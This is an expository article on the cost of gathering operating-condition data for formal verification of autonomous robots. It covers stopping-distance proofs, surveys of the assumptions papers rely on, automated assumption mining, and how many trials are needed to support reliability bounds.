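# The cost of obtaining operating-condition information for the formal verification of autonomous systems

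## Why a proof needs facts about the place of operation

Formal verification means showing, by mathematical proof or exhaustive computation, that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers apply it to autonomous systems, which are robots, vehicles and aircraft that receive a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. Whether such a system behaves safely depends partly on operating conditions its designers did not choose, such as how slippery the ground is or how fast people and other vehicles move. A proof of safety covers only the conditions written into it, so somebody has to find out what the conditions are where the system will operate.

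### What goes in and what comes out

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual verification procedure as having three inputs. The system model, S, describes how the machine behaves. The environment model, E, describes the operating conditions and how they may change. The specification, Φ, states the requirement precisely enough to prove or refute. The verification tool returns YES if S satisfies Φ in E and NO if it does not. A NO normally comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the requirement, and some tools provide a certificate of correctness with a YES.

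Several techniques can produce the answer. Model checking automatically goes through every state of a model and tests whether the property holds in each (Luckcuck, 2021, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*). Theorem proving builds a formal proof of the property, usually with software doing part of the work, and can handle systems with infinitely many states. Reachability analysis computes the set of possible solutions of a dynamic system whose starting state and inputs are uncertain, so that an engineer can look for dangerous states among them (*Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs*, 2017).

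None of these techniques produces E by itself. A probabilistic model checker, for example, can explore the consequences of a behaviour only after an engineer has entered its probability. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* mentions a team that ran small simulations of a pilotless aircraft just to get the probabilities and timings for its formal model.

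In older applications E was easy to obtain. If S is the code of a device driver, then E can be a model of the operating system, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out, and people wrote the operating system, so its behaviour can be looked up. Engineers could also let the modelled environment do more than the real one ever would. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this carries over to a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and where a model that permits nearly everything produces too many false alarms to be useful. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) likewise warns that a faithful and precise environment model may be difficult or impossible to provide. Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still list the unpredictable physical environment among the main external challenges.

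### The stopping-distance rule

Take a robot that drives straight towards a shelf at speed v. Between the moment its sensors could first react to the shelf and the moment the brakes act, a reaction time T passes. The robot still moves at full speed during that time and covers a distance vT. The brakes then slow it at a constant rate b, so that its speed t seconds into braking is v − bt, which reaches zero when t = v/b. The average speed while braking is v/2, and the braking distance is therefore (v/2) × (v/b), or v²/(2b). Together:

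stopping distance = vT + v²/(2b)

At v = 2 m/s, with T = 0.2 s and b = 4 m/s², the robot covers 0.4 m before the brakes act and 0.5 m afterwards, so it needs 0.9 m to stop.

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves a more general version with the theorem prover KeYmaera, which did 85% of the proof steps in the study automatically. The robot may follow curves and may still be speeding up when the reaction time begins. If that acceleration is zero, the safety distance reduces to the rule above. Because b is a symbol in the proof, the theorem holds for every positive value of b, and nobody has to redo the proof when a robot of the same kind moves to another building.

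The value of b does need to be checked again in the other building. On a level floor, tyres cannot slow a robot faster than the coefficient of friction times the acceleration of gravity, so b = 4 m/s² requires a coefficient of at least about 0.41, as well as strong enough brakes. Algebra cannot establish whether a particular floor offers that much grip on a damp morning. If the true value is 2 m/s², the robot needs 1.4 m to stop. If its reaction time starts only 0.9 m from the shelf, it hits the shelf at about 1.4 m/s. The derivation is correct, but the value of b put into it was wrong.

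Mitsch and colleagues note that one can set b to the minimum specification of the brakes or to the braking power that the current terrain allows. The first figure stands on a data sheet, the second requires someone to go and measure. (An engineer can also pick a very low b to be safe, at a price in speed and usefulness.)

More realistic versions of the rule tend to contain more such numbers. If people walk about, the robot also needs an upper bound V on their speed. The robot in the example takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and a person approaching at 1 m/s covers 0.7 m in that time, so the gap has to be 1.6 m for the robot to stop before they touch. Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions that allow for errors in the robot's measured position, for errors in its measured speed, and for brakes that deliver less than the controller commanded. Each version makes the assumptions easier to believe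 but adds another bound that someone has to obtain.

### From the model to the real floor

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of the assumptions in 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, put the link between a proof and a real machine into one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ stands for "satisfies", ∧ for "and", ⇒ for "implies". The letters are easiest to follow with the braking robot at hand.

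| Symbol | Meaning | For the braking robot |
|---|---|---|
| m | The model of the system | The equations of motion, with b = 4 and T = 0.2 |
| x | Data and other material from the design stage | The log of brake tests behind the figure b = 4 |
| Ĝ | The guarantee about the model | The modelled robot stops within 0.9 m |
| w | The real system | The robot itself, with its actual tyres and brakes |
| e | The conditions it meets in operation | The floor, including its wet patches |
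| u | All four together: w, e, m and x | This robot on this floor, paired with this model and this log |
| A | The assumption | Speed is at most 2 m/s, reaction time at most 0.2 s, and braking at least 4 m/s² |
| G | The guarantee about the real system | The real robot stops within 0.9 m |

If the model has the property, and the assumption is true of this pairing of model and reality, then the real robot in its real surroundings has the property too. A guarantee is the property that a proof establishes, and the proof alone establishes only Ĝ (read "G hat"). An assumption is a checkable statement about the system or its surroundings on which the proof rests. Li and colleagues require assumptions to be checkable, so their survey leaves out statements like "the environment behaves reasonably", which no observation could contradict.

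Some of a proof's assumptions are about the design data. For systems with learned components, a common assumption is that observations in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the model. If the surroundings change so that this stops being true, a guarantee that depends on it is no longer justified, even though the proof is still valid.

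Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their formula is weaker than that and seems the better guide. If the floor is slicker than assumed, the robot may well stop in time anyway, perhaps because it was only doing 1 m/s. A false assumption removes the reason for believing that the robot is safe, but does not itself make the robot unsafe.

### What reasoning can settle and what it cannot

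Before anyone takes measurements on the floor, reasoning can show which facts matter. The rule includes b but not the colour of the floor, though colour could affect T if a camera depends on it. Reasoning can also show how large b must be. If the robot has a clear distance d ahead, the rule rearranges to b ≥ v²/(2(d − vT)), so with 1.4 m of clear floor b must be at least 2 m/s². The engineer still has to measure the actual value of b on the floor.

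The literature almost unanimously separates proving something about a model from showing that the model matches reality. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, say that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. They regard getting the formal model to agree with the assumptions of earlier design stages as the largest barrier to certification. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, separates the question of whether a robot's internal picture of the world still matches reality from whether the robot understood the request.

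Simulation can replace measurement of operating conditions for some purposes, such as finding bugs. Luckcuck cites a comparison in which a crude simulator reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. But a simulator uses whatever friction value it is given and cannot correct it. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robotic arm for grabbing space debris in which requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware on the test bench.

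Newer methods work without an explicit model of the system. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) computes reachable states from recorded inputs and states. The result encloses every trajectory consistent with the recordings and a bound on the noise. This saves the work of writing equations, but the recordings and the noise bound still have to come from observation, and more recordings give a tighter result.

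### Two kinds of not knowing

A sensor might miss an obstacle once in a thousand looks, unpredictably. This is randomness, and watching the sensor for longer will not make it miss less often. If nobody knows whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a hundred, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more data can reduce. Both can be present in the same number, but formal models can represent them separately. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a series of increasingly expressive models that introduces chance early and limited knowledge of the probabilities only in the last model.

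The line between epistemic uncertainty and chance is not always sharp. Grip that varies from one square metre to the next looks random to an engineer who has only an average, but much less so to one who has mapped the floor. Epistemic uncertainty matters more for the cost of verification, because an engineer can pay to reduce it. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, also point to "unknown unknowns", aspects of the surroundings that nobody anticipated when designing the system. These are worse because it is hard to budget for measuring them.

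The length of that list depends on the place. In a warehouse, the owner chose the floor, knows where the shelves are and decides who may walk in the aisles. There are few surfaces, so an engineer who measures braking on each one is nearly done. The owner can also often make an assumption true instead of checking it, by resurfacing a slippery ramp or setting a speed limit for forklifts. The owner's control is never complete, though, because spills still happen.

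In a forest the same robot meets wet leaves, roots, mud, frost and slopes, sometimes within a few metres, and a value of b from July is a poor guide to its value in November. A forest is an unstructured environment, meaning that nobody built it or controls it for the machine and that its relevant conditions are not all known or listed beforehand. Most places fall between a forest and a fully controlled environment. Leahy and colleagues consider assembly plants so controlled that they call the robots there automated rather than autonomous. They describe roads as relatively structured, and expect homes to vary in ways that roads do not.

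Car makers handle this by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system should work, such as certain roads, weather or hours of the day. For the warehouse robot it might be "indoors, on dry sealed concrete". This narrows the list of facts to find out, but someone still has to establish them, for example by measuring how dry sealed concrete behaves under the robot's tyres.

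### What counts as cost

Money is the obvious cost: staff, instruments, the hire of a test site. The other costs do not always convert into money.

Expert labour is one cost of obtaining this information. According to *Sciduction* (2012), which deals with proofs about a program's timing and power use, engineers took several months to model a relatively simple microcontroller by hand. Tools have improved since then, but a forest is likely to be harder to model than a microcontroller, because it has no manual and keeps changing. Li and colleagues add that even stating an assumption precisely takes expertise in the field concerned.

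Luckcuck notes that physical tests are often slow and awkward to set up, and that they can endanger the testers early in development. For example, testers have to make a robot skid to learn how it brakes on a slick floor.

Some places of operation are also hard to reach, and getting there may well cost more than taking the measurements. The case studies that Farrell and colleagues collected include a spacecraft that grasps debris in orbit, a drone that inspects underground mines without satellite positioning, and an underwater vehicle that follows pipes through currents, in water whose effect on the vehicle is only partly known.

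Measuring how often a rare event happens can take too long to be practical. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle required to have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. A single vehicle running day and night would need about 114 years to log a million hours. A fleet would need less time, but Leahy and colleagues observe that collecting enough real-world data to check the requirement directly would mean keeping unverified vehicles on the road for a long time.

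## Listing the facts a proof depends on

To find out what data a proof will require, an engineer starts by listing the facts it depends on. Some are easy to list, because every symbol in the formula that stands for a property of the robot or its surroundings needs a value. Others are harder to spot because no symbol stands for them. They come from the choice of equations or from treating a sensor as perfect.

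### Why the form of a fact matters

Two facts can each take half a line to state in a proof, yet one can cost far more to obtain than the other. Much of the difference comes from the form of the facts.

A fixed bound, such as "the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s²", is a single number that has to hold on every occasion. To set it, the engineer needs the worst case rather than an average, which a data sheet sometimes supplies. Mitsch and colleagues assign no probabilities to the values inside their bounds on sensor and actuator error, because the proof has to cover all of them.

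Other assumptions describe a set of possible situations. Most of these ground-robot proofs require the robot to start at a standstill, which anyone can check by looking at it. The people around it may change direction at any time, an assumption that needs no checking because it rules nothing out. Limits on the robot's surroundings are hard to check. If a proof allows wet patches only up to half a metre long, somebody has to look for longer ones.

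Estimating a probability requires repeated trials in conditions like those of operation, and rarer events need more trials. Li and colleagues recommend that papers state two separate risks: the chance that a run of the system breaks the guarantee, and the chance that the data behind the claim were misleading. Engineers can also use a distribution to set a bound. Mitsch and colleagues suggest measuring how obstacle speeds vary and taking two standard deviations as the limit. If the speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of obstacles will still exceed the mean plus two standard deviations, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

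Assumptions about how people and other vehicles behave are hard to support with past observations, because behaviour can change, though a site rule sometimes constrains it. Measuring sensor and perception errors requires a reference to compare the sensor's output with. When a camera misses a shelf, for example, someone has to know where the shelf actually was, which usually requires a better instrument or a person to review the images.

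### Four safety proofs and what each one needs

Mitsch and colleagues proved four notions of safety for the same kind of robot, and the differences between them show how the list grows.

Static safety means that the robot never touches a stationary obstacle. With v for speed, b for braking, T for reaction time and A for the greatest acceleration, the robot may speed up or choose a new curve only if the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

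v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT)

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the distance the robot travels if it accelerates throughout the reaction time, plus the extra braking distance that this acceleration requires. For the robot in the earlier example, with v = 2 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and T = 0.2 s, allowing an acceleration of 1 m/s² raises the total distance from 0.9 m to 1.03 m.

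Under passive safety, obstacles can move, and the robot is guaranteed to be stationary if a collision happens. This adds V, the upper bound on the obstacles' speed, to the list. Because the example robot may now be accelerating when it has to react, it takes T + (v + AT)/b = 0.75 seconds to stop instead of 0.7, and an obstacle can approach throughout that time.

A robot can satisfy passive safety and still stop so close to a moving forklift that the forklift has no room to brake. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave the other party enough space to stop, so the engineer needs to know the other party's reaction time τ and minimum braking b₀. These add τV + V²/(2b₀) to the required distance.

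Passive orientation safety is meant for robots that cannot see in every direction. The robot is responsible only for obstacles inside its field of view, and it must be able to stop before it leaves the area it could see when it chose its path. This introduces a new number, the angle of view, and a new assumption about others, that nobody drives into the robot from its blind side.

| Safety notion | Numbers the engineer needs | What has to be true of others | Distance for the example robot |
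|---|---|---|---|
| Static | b, A, T | They never move | 1.03 m |
| Passive | b, A, T, V | They never exceed V | 1.78 m |
| Passive friendly | b, A, T, V, τ, b₀ | They never exceed V, react within τ and can brake at b₀ | 2.53 m |
| Passive orientation | b, A, T, V, angle of view | They never exceed V and keep clear of the robot's blind side | 1.78 m to anything visible |

The distances assume obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, react within 0.5 s and brake at 2 m/s² or better.

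Passive friendly safety is a stronger guarantee than passive safety and requires more facts. Static safety fits this pattern less well. It makes the strongest promise, that no collision will occur, but needs the fewest numbers because it assumes that nothing else moves. That assumption may be true in a locked storeroom at night, but in a shop it is false within seconds, and the guarantee then no longer holds, however carefully b and T are determined. The number of facts a proof depends on is therefore a poor measure of the cost of obtaining them unless one also considers how easily each could be false.

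Imperfect equipment adds more facts to the list. A position error of up to 10 cm adds 10 cm to the 1.78 m needed for passive safety. A speedometer that may be wrong by 0.2 m/s adds about 21 cm, and brakes that sometimes deliver only half of what the controller commands add 1.16 m. The ranking of these facts by added distance depends on the error sizes chosen, but an engineer can work it out before anyone visits the site.

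Extra facts can also make a robot more useful without making it any safer. With a single V for every obstacle, the robot must assume that even a shelf could move at walking pace. Mitsch and colleagues proved another version in which each obstacle has its own maximum speed. They also calculated how much the cautious assumption slows a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 s. With 1.25 m to the nearest obstacle, the robot can travel at up to 1.48 m/s if obstacles are stationary, but only 0.77 m/s if they might move at 1 m/s. With 0.25 m, as in a doorway, the limit drops from 0.61 m/s to 0.12 m/s.

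Another table in the same article is meant to give safe distances among moving obstacles, but it wrongly repeats the figures for stationary ones. For this robot at 1 m/s, with obstacles moving at the same speed, the table gives 0.61 m, while the proved formula gives 1.70 m. The theorem prover checked the formula but not the table, so whoever fills in the list should calculate the distances from the formula.

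All four notions concern safety, and a robot that never moves is safe. Proving that the robot also reaches its goal requires different facts. For a robot crossing an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle always stays above some minimum speed, since otherwise it could park in the way. A forklift's data sheet may list its top speed, but not a guarantee that it will keep moving. Mitsch and colleagues remark that the conditions for reaching a goal are "often prohibitively many".

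### Computing the list

Reading off symbols requires a formula, but many controllers exist only as block diagrams in Simulink, a graphical language for modelling control systems, and nobody has worked out by hand which inputs they work correctly for. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes EPIcuRus, a tool that takes a component and a requirement and automatically searches for a condition on the component's inputs under which the requirement holds.

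The tool first checks whether the requirement holds for every input, in which case no assumption is needed, or for none, in which case the component is faulty. Otherwise it simulates the component on a few hundred test inputs and labels each run as a pass or a fail. It then uses genetic programming to search for a formula that separates the passes from the fails. The search starts with 500 candidate formulas and recombines and alters them at random over 100 generations, giving preference to those that score well. A model checker called QVtrace then checks whether the component meets the requirement whenever its inputs satisfy the best formula. If QVtrace can't prove this, the tool runs more tests and searches again.

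The scoring rule rewards a formula for being correct and for covering many inputs. If 120 of 300 test inputs satisfy a candidate formula and 114 of those runs pass, the candidate scores 114/120, or 0.95. A formula that covers 100 test inputs, all of which pass, scores 1 plus a bonus of 100/300, or about 1.33. The bonus matters because a narrow condition is easy to get right but not very useful. "The input is exactly zero" may guarantee the requirement, but an engineer would then have to show that the input is always zero. The ideal is the weakest assumption, which permits every input for which the requirement holds, because it leaves the least to show about the real world.

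Gaaloul and colleagues tried the tool on 94 requirements for 12 components, 11 from a public set by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin and one from a satellite. QVtrace could not handle 27 of the requirements. It proved 47 without any assumption and found one that failed for every input. The other 19 needed an assumption. The researchers varied how the inputs for these could change over time, which produced 32 test cases, and ran each case 100 times, with an hour per run.

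Genetic programming found a provably correct assumption in at least one run for 31 of the 32 cases, compared with 26 for decision trees (the tool's earlier method) and 22 for random search. Success rates across all runs were similar, at 47.9%, 46.7% and 48.9% respectively. The more useful difference is that the assumptions from genetic programming admitted more inputs, on average about 50 of 100 sampled, compared with 30 for decision trees and 42 for random search.

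Searching for the widest condition risks producing an incorrect one. For one controller of two water tanks, the requirement holds if a certain input is below 0.58 or at least 2. One run of genetic programming returned "at most 0.5855 or at least 2.0065", which is nearly the same but incorrect. The model checker is meant to catch such errors.

The satellite component keeps the ESAIL microsatellite pointing the right way. One of its requirements limits the torque it may command when the satellite already points where it should. The researchers and engineers wrote the assumption by hand, requiring an expression of ten terms in the satellite's rotation speeds and the momentum of its reaction wheels to stay between −1 and 1. QVtrace could neither prove nor refute the requirement under this assumption, because the formula was too complex for it.

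Gaaloul and colleagues then ran the search 100 times, for five hours each, without requiring a proof. The assumption's upper and lower limits each have two terms that dominate their value, and these turned up in 59 to 88 of the 100 results. The search rarely found the small terms, and its coefficients were right only to within an order of magnitude. The engineers still considered the results useful for spotting design flaws. When the researchers instead had the tool look for simpler assumptions that QVtrace could confirm, it found some in about six hours.

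The largest term is 783.3 times the rotation speed about one axis. If the other terms are zero, that speed has to stay below about 0.0013, but the test inputs ran up to 0.005. Someone must still establish how fast the satellite turns in orbit and how far the component's estimate of that speed can be wrong. The tool did not discover the range up to 0.005 either, because the researchers set the input ranges before the search began.

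An engineer can also mine assumptions from simulation traces without a model checker, which is in effect how the 100 satellite runs were used. This works for components too large or too complex to verify. However, the resulting assumptions summarize only the simulated runs, so their correctness is another item on the list to test.

Weakest assumptions are especially useful for cameras because the behaviour of an image-recognition network is so hard to specify. One can leave the network out of the analysis and ask which sequences of outputs would keep the robot safe. Gaaloul and colleagues mention older methods that learn such assumptions exactly if the component and its surroundings are finite-state machines. They reject these methods for components with continuous behaviour, but an output of "shelf seen" or "shelf not seen" in each frame is simple enough for them to handle.

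Suppose the example robot moves at a steady 2 m/s and its camera delivers a frame every 0.1 s. The brakes act 0.1 s after a frame in which the detector reports a shelf, and the robot then brakes to a stop. In the worst case, the first frame comes 0.1 s after the shelf has come into range, so the reaction time is 0.2 s, as before. Every missed frame adds another 0.1 s. If the shelf comes into range at 1.4 m, the robot can still stop in time after two missed frames, when it needs 1.3 m, but not after three, when it needs 1.5 m. The weakest assumption about the detector that guarantees a stop in time is therefore that it reports the shelf in at least one of the first three frames.

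This is a much weaker claim than "the detector works". Neither false alarms nor isolated misses matter for safety, although false alarms would matter for a proof that the robot makes progress. The engineer still has to measure how often the detector misses three frames in a row on this site. If it missed each frame independently one time in a hundred, it would miss all three about once in a million approaches. But glare from a window can easily last longer than 0.3 s and spoil all three frames, so an engineer who measures the miss rate for single frames and cubes it may be far too optimistic.

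### What published proofs list

Li and colleagues examined the assumptions and guarantees that researchers wrote down in 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on methods that check or correct a system while it runs. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, or about four and three per paper.

They first marked every guarantee, every assumption behind it and anything the paper said about what happens if the assumption fails. Because authors often make assumptions without using the word "assume", they also searched for phrases such as "given", "subject to" and "provided that". They sorted the statements under labels, which they revised until new papers fitted without changes, ending with 14 labels for assumptions and 9 for guarantees. They then grouped the 14 into four broad categories and coded a sample of 10–20%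 twice to check consistency.

One assumption can carry several labels, so the percentages below are shares of the 637 labels that Li and colleagues assigned.

| Category | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the mathematics represents the system, whether the model is accurate, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, people, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
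| Physical | 18.7% | Physical behaviour, limits of actuators, starting conditions, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

One label, for the mathematical form a paper uses to represent its system, accounts for 35.5% of the total, while surroundings and other agents make up 7.1%. Li and colleagues also tried to write every assumption as a formula and recorded the notation they needed. Only 14.1% of the elements of that notation came from probability and statistics, and these papers express much of their uncertainty as fixed worst-case bounds.

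Safety is the most common kind of guarantee, at 27% of the labels. But perception assumptions make up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees about performance or about whether a workable plan exists. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without saying so. As an example of stating such an assumption properly, they cite a 2021 proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, which holds only if at most a stated number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length.

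Li and colleagues' conclusion is plausible, but their counts alone do not establish it. Sensing would also have a low share if it hardly mattered to the problems in many of the papers, and the survey does not report how many proofs needed a sensing assumption and lacked one. Li and colleagues concede that they may have counted some sensing assumptions under the broad label for mathematical form, that page limits may explain some omissions, and that their selection probably contains too few perception papers. Still, gaps in the treatment of sensing are easy to find in individual papers. For example, Mitsch and colleagues are unusually thorough about errors in position, speed and braking, but they leave an explicit treatment of error in the measured distance to an obstacle for future work.

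### How a missing assumption comes to light

The least harmful sign of a missing assumption is a spurious failure, in which the verification tool reports a violation that could never occur in use. The satellite component failed its torque requirement when QVtrace examined it alone, because the tool could give it combinations of speed and momentum that the rest of the satellite might never produce. Without the missing assumption, engineers might have searched for a fault in a sound algorithm. While tracking down the assumption, the researchers also found discrepancies between the model and the satellite's design documents, and the engineers corrected the documents.

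Vacuous proofs are more dangerous, since the tool reports success. The statement "if the assumptions hold, the robot is safe" is true but worthless when the assumptions cannot all hold at once. Less extreme cases can be harder to notice. In the simplest obstacle model that Mitsch and colleagues used, an obstacle can change its speed instantly. This would have made passive friendly safety trivial to prove, because an obstacle that can stop instantly needs no room to brake. They replaced that model with one in which obstacles take time to slow down.

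It helps to check what the assumptions still permit. When obstacles may move at 2 m/s, the slowest to react of Mitsch and colleagues' example robots, at 0.1 s, has a maximum safe speed of zero in a doorway, so it is safe there because it cannot go through. Trying to prove that the robot reaches its goal would expose this immediately. Counting the situations the assumptions permit would too, and the bonus in EPIcuRus does roughly that.

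Engineers discover some missing assumptions only in the field. Suppose the warehouse has a ramp that slopes down at 5 degrees towards the shelves. Tyres that can slow the robot at no more than 4 m/s² on a level floor can slow it at only about 3.1 m/s² on the ramp, because gravity pulls it downhill. The robot then needs 1.04 m to stop instead of 0.9 m. The engineers may have measured b carefully on a level stretch of the same concrete. The slope was never on their list because whoever wrote the equations of motion assumed a level floor, so the formula has no symbol for slope.

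## Working out how much data each fact needs

No number of measurements can prove a worst-case bound. Suppose an engineer brakes the warehouse robot 300 times and it slows at 4 m/s² or better every time. The next stop may still fall short, perhaps on an untested patch of floor. The stopping-distance proof assumes that b is always at least 4 m/s², but the measurements support only a weaker statement, such as "at 95% confidence, at most 1% of the robot's stops on this floor fall short of 4 m/s²". The 95% confidence level allows for the chance that the 300 stops were unusually good.

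Even the weaker statement holds only for conditions like those of the sample. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Test cases have to be statistically representative of later inputs, and the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Similarly, three hundred stops on one square metre in a single morning are hardly more than one sample of the floor, because they share that morning's dust and temperature.

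### The zero-failure rule

Let ε be the highest failure probability per trial that the engineer can accept, and suppose that the robot's true probability is exactly ε. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − ε, so n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a worse robot this chance is smaller still. The engineer wants such a robot to have at most a small chance β of getting through the test without a failure:

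(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(β) / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05 (95% confidence), this is 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Accepted failure probability | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
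| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 13.8 million |

The number of trials grows slowly with the required confidence. Reducing the risk of being misled from 5% to one in a million multiplies the trials by less than five, whereas showing a failure probability ten times lower always takes about ten times as many. For small ε, the rule at 95% confidence gives about 3/ε trials. A limit of one failure in 10⁹ hours therefore takes about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years for a single machine.

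The engineer had to establish how often the detector for the robot's camera misses a shelf in three frames in a row. Showing that this happens in at most one approach in a million requires about 3 million approaches without such a miss. At ten seconds each, they would take nearly a year, running day and night.

A robot that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail the test. A robot with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the accepted level, passes all 299 trials only 22% of the time, and even one with a probability of 0.1% passes only 74% of the time. An engineer can plan for this by allowing one failure, which raises the test to 473 trials, or two, which raises it to 628. The engineer has to choose the number of allowed failures beforehand, because continuing until the record looks good enough would make the stated confidence false.

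Repairing the robot after a failure can make it less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure.

A proof also tends to rely on several facts at once. If ten facts each have a 1% chance of being false on a given occasion, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 10%. The risks of a misleading sample add up in the same way, so ten statements at 95% confidence may give only 50% confidence in all of them together. To keep the overall chance of a false fact to 1% and the overall confidence at 95%, with an even split across the ten facts, each fact needs ε = 0.001 and β = 0.005, which takes 5,296 trials per fact and 52,960 in all.

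The engineer could instead skip the proof and send the whole robot towards a shelf 299 times. This is much cheaper, but the result covers only the speeds and distances tested. With the proof, the engineer can reuse a measured b in the formula whenever the speed limit or the layout changes.

### When the data also choose the bound

So far the engineer has fixed the bound before testing it, but it often makes more sense to measure first and take the bound from the results. For a single number, this requires the same amount of data. If the engineer records 299 independent stops and sets b to the lowest value among them, then at 95% confidence at least 99% of future stops will match or exceed b.

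With several numbers to choose, the data requirement grows. Say the engineer wants a formula for stopping distance with five coefficients: one each for the effects of speed, load, slope and temperature, and a constant. The formula should lie above every measured stopping distance but no higher than it has to. Control engineers solve such problems with the scenario approach, which finds the best design that satisfies every sampled situation. A sufficient number of samples is

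N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

N is the number of independently sampled situations, and d is the number of values the engineer chooses. ε is the accepted probability that a new situation violates the chosen design, and β is the risk that the sample was so unrepresentative that the true probability exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 5, the calculation gives 200 × (13.8155 + 5) = 3,763.1, which rounds up to 3,764 stops.

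The formula includes d because a design with more adjustable values can fit its own samples more closely. In a convex problem, at most d of the samples determine the best design, and removing any other sample would leave it unchanged. A problem is convex if any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and the quantity to minimize has no false low points where a search could get stuck. Fitting the five coefficients is a convex problem if the formula being fitted is a weighted sum. The formula above gives no guarantee for training a neural network, because that problem is not convex.

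The formula also overestimates how many samples are needed. An exact calculation for the same ε, β and d gives about 2,300, and for d = 1 this calculation reduces to the zero-failure rule. Neither method requires knowing how the situations are distributed, which is a large advantage where nobody has measured the distribution. The samples still have to come from the place where the robot will work.

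### Combinations of conditions

Five conditions might affect how the robot brakes: the type of surface, moisture, tyre wear, load and slope. With four levels of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. If the engineer wants to test the 1% limit in every combination, with 299 trials for each, the total is 306,176 trials. At two minutes per stop, the tests would run for 14 months without a break. A sixth condition with four levels would quadruple the total.

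Even this total is too low for a claim about all the combinations together. A test at 95% confidence passes up to one in twenty of the combinations that just exceed the limit, so with 1,024 tests about 50 bad combinations could pass. To be 95% confident in the whole table, the engineer has to divide β by 1,024. Each combination then needs 988 trials, and the total exceeds one million.

If a statement about the average failure rate is enough, 299 stops drawn at random from normal operation will do, however many conditions there are. But the robot could then fail every time in a combination of conditions that makes up 0.9% of its work without exceeding the 1% limit. The average can also change when a wetter winter or a new product line makes bad combinations more common, even if the robot behaves the same way in each of them.

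All of this depends on someone having listed the conditions and their levels. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write that environments that change abruptly and may include adversaries lead to an "unreasonably large number of test scenarios". In such environments, the count of 1,024 would be only a lower limit.

### Where structure saves data

Knowledge of how the conditions act can replace most of these trials. On a level floor, a heavier robot presses harder on its tyres and gains grip in proportion, so the load cancels out as long as the brakes are strong enough. The effect of slope can be calculated from gravity, as for the 5-degree ramp. Only surface, moisture and wear still need trials, and their 64 combinations require 19,136.

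Monotonicity reduces the number of tests further. If grip only ever gets worse with moisture and wear, the engineer can test the wettest floor with the most worn tyres and apply the result to all the milder cases. The four surfaces have no such order, so each still needs its own test, for a total of 4 × 299 = 1,196 stops. The robot must then drive more slowly on dry concrete, because it has to treat it as wet. The assumption also needs checking, since on some dry surfaces a worn tyre grips as well as a new one or better. This exception doesn't affect the result if wet and worn is still the worst combination. Monotonicity can also fail for a camera, which may not work in darkness or in glare but work well in between.

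A third kind of structure is a lack of interaction. If each condition multiplies the grip by its own factor, regardless of the other conditions, the engineer has to estimate only one starting value and three factors for each of the five conditions, or 16 numbers in total. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough for that, and they also include every pair of levels from different conditions once. However, the engineer cannot tell from the results whether the assumption is wrong, because there are as many unknowns as combinations. It probably is wrong here, since tread matters much more on a wet floor than on a dry one.

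Assuming that failures are independent can reduce the data needed more than anything else, but it is also the easiest assumption to get wrong. If the camera's misses were independent from frame to frame, 299 frames, or half a minute of recording, could replace the 3 million approaches. The assumption therefore removes the need for almost a year of data, and glare from one window can make it false.

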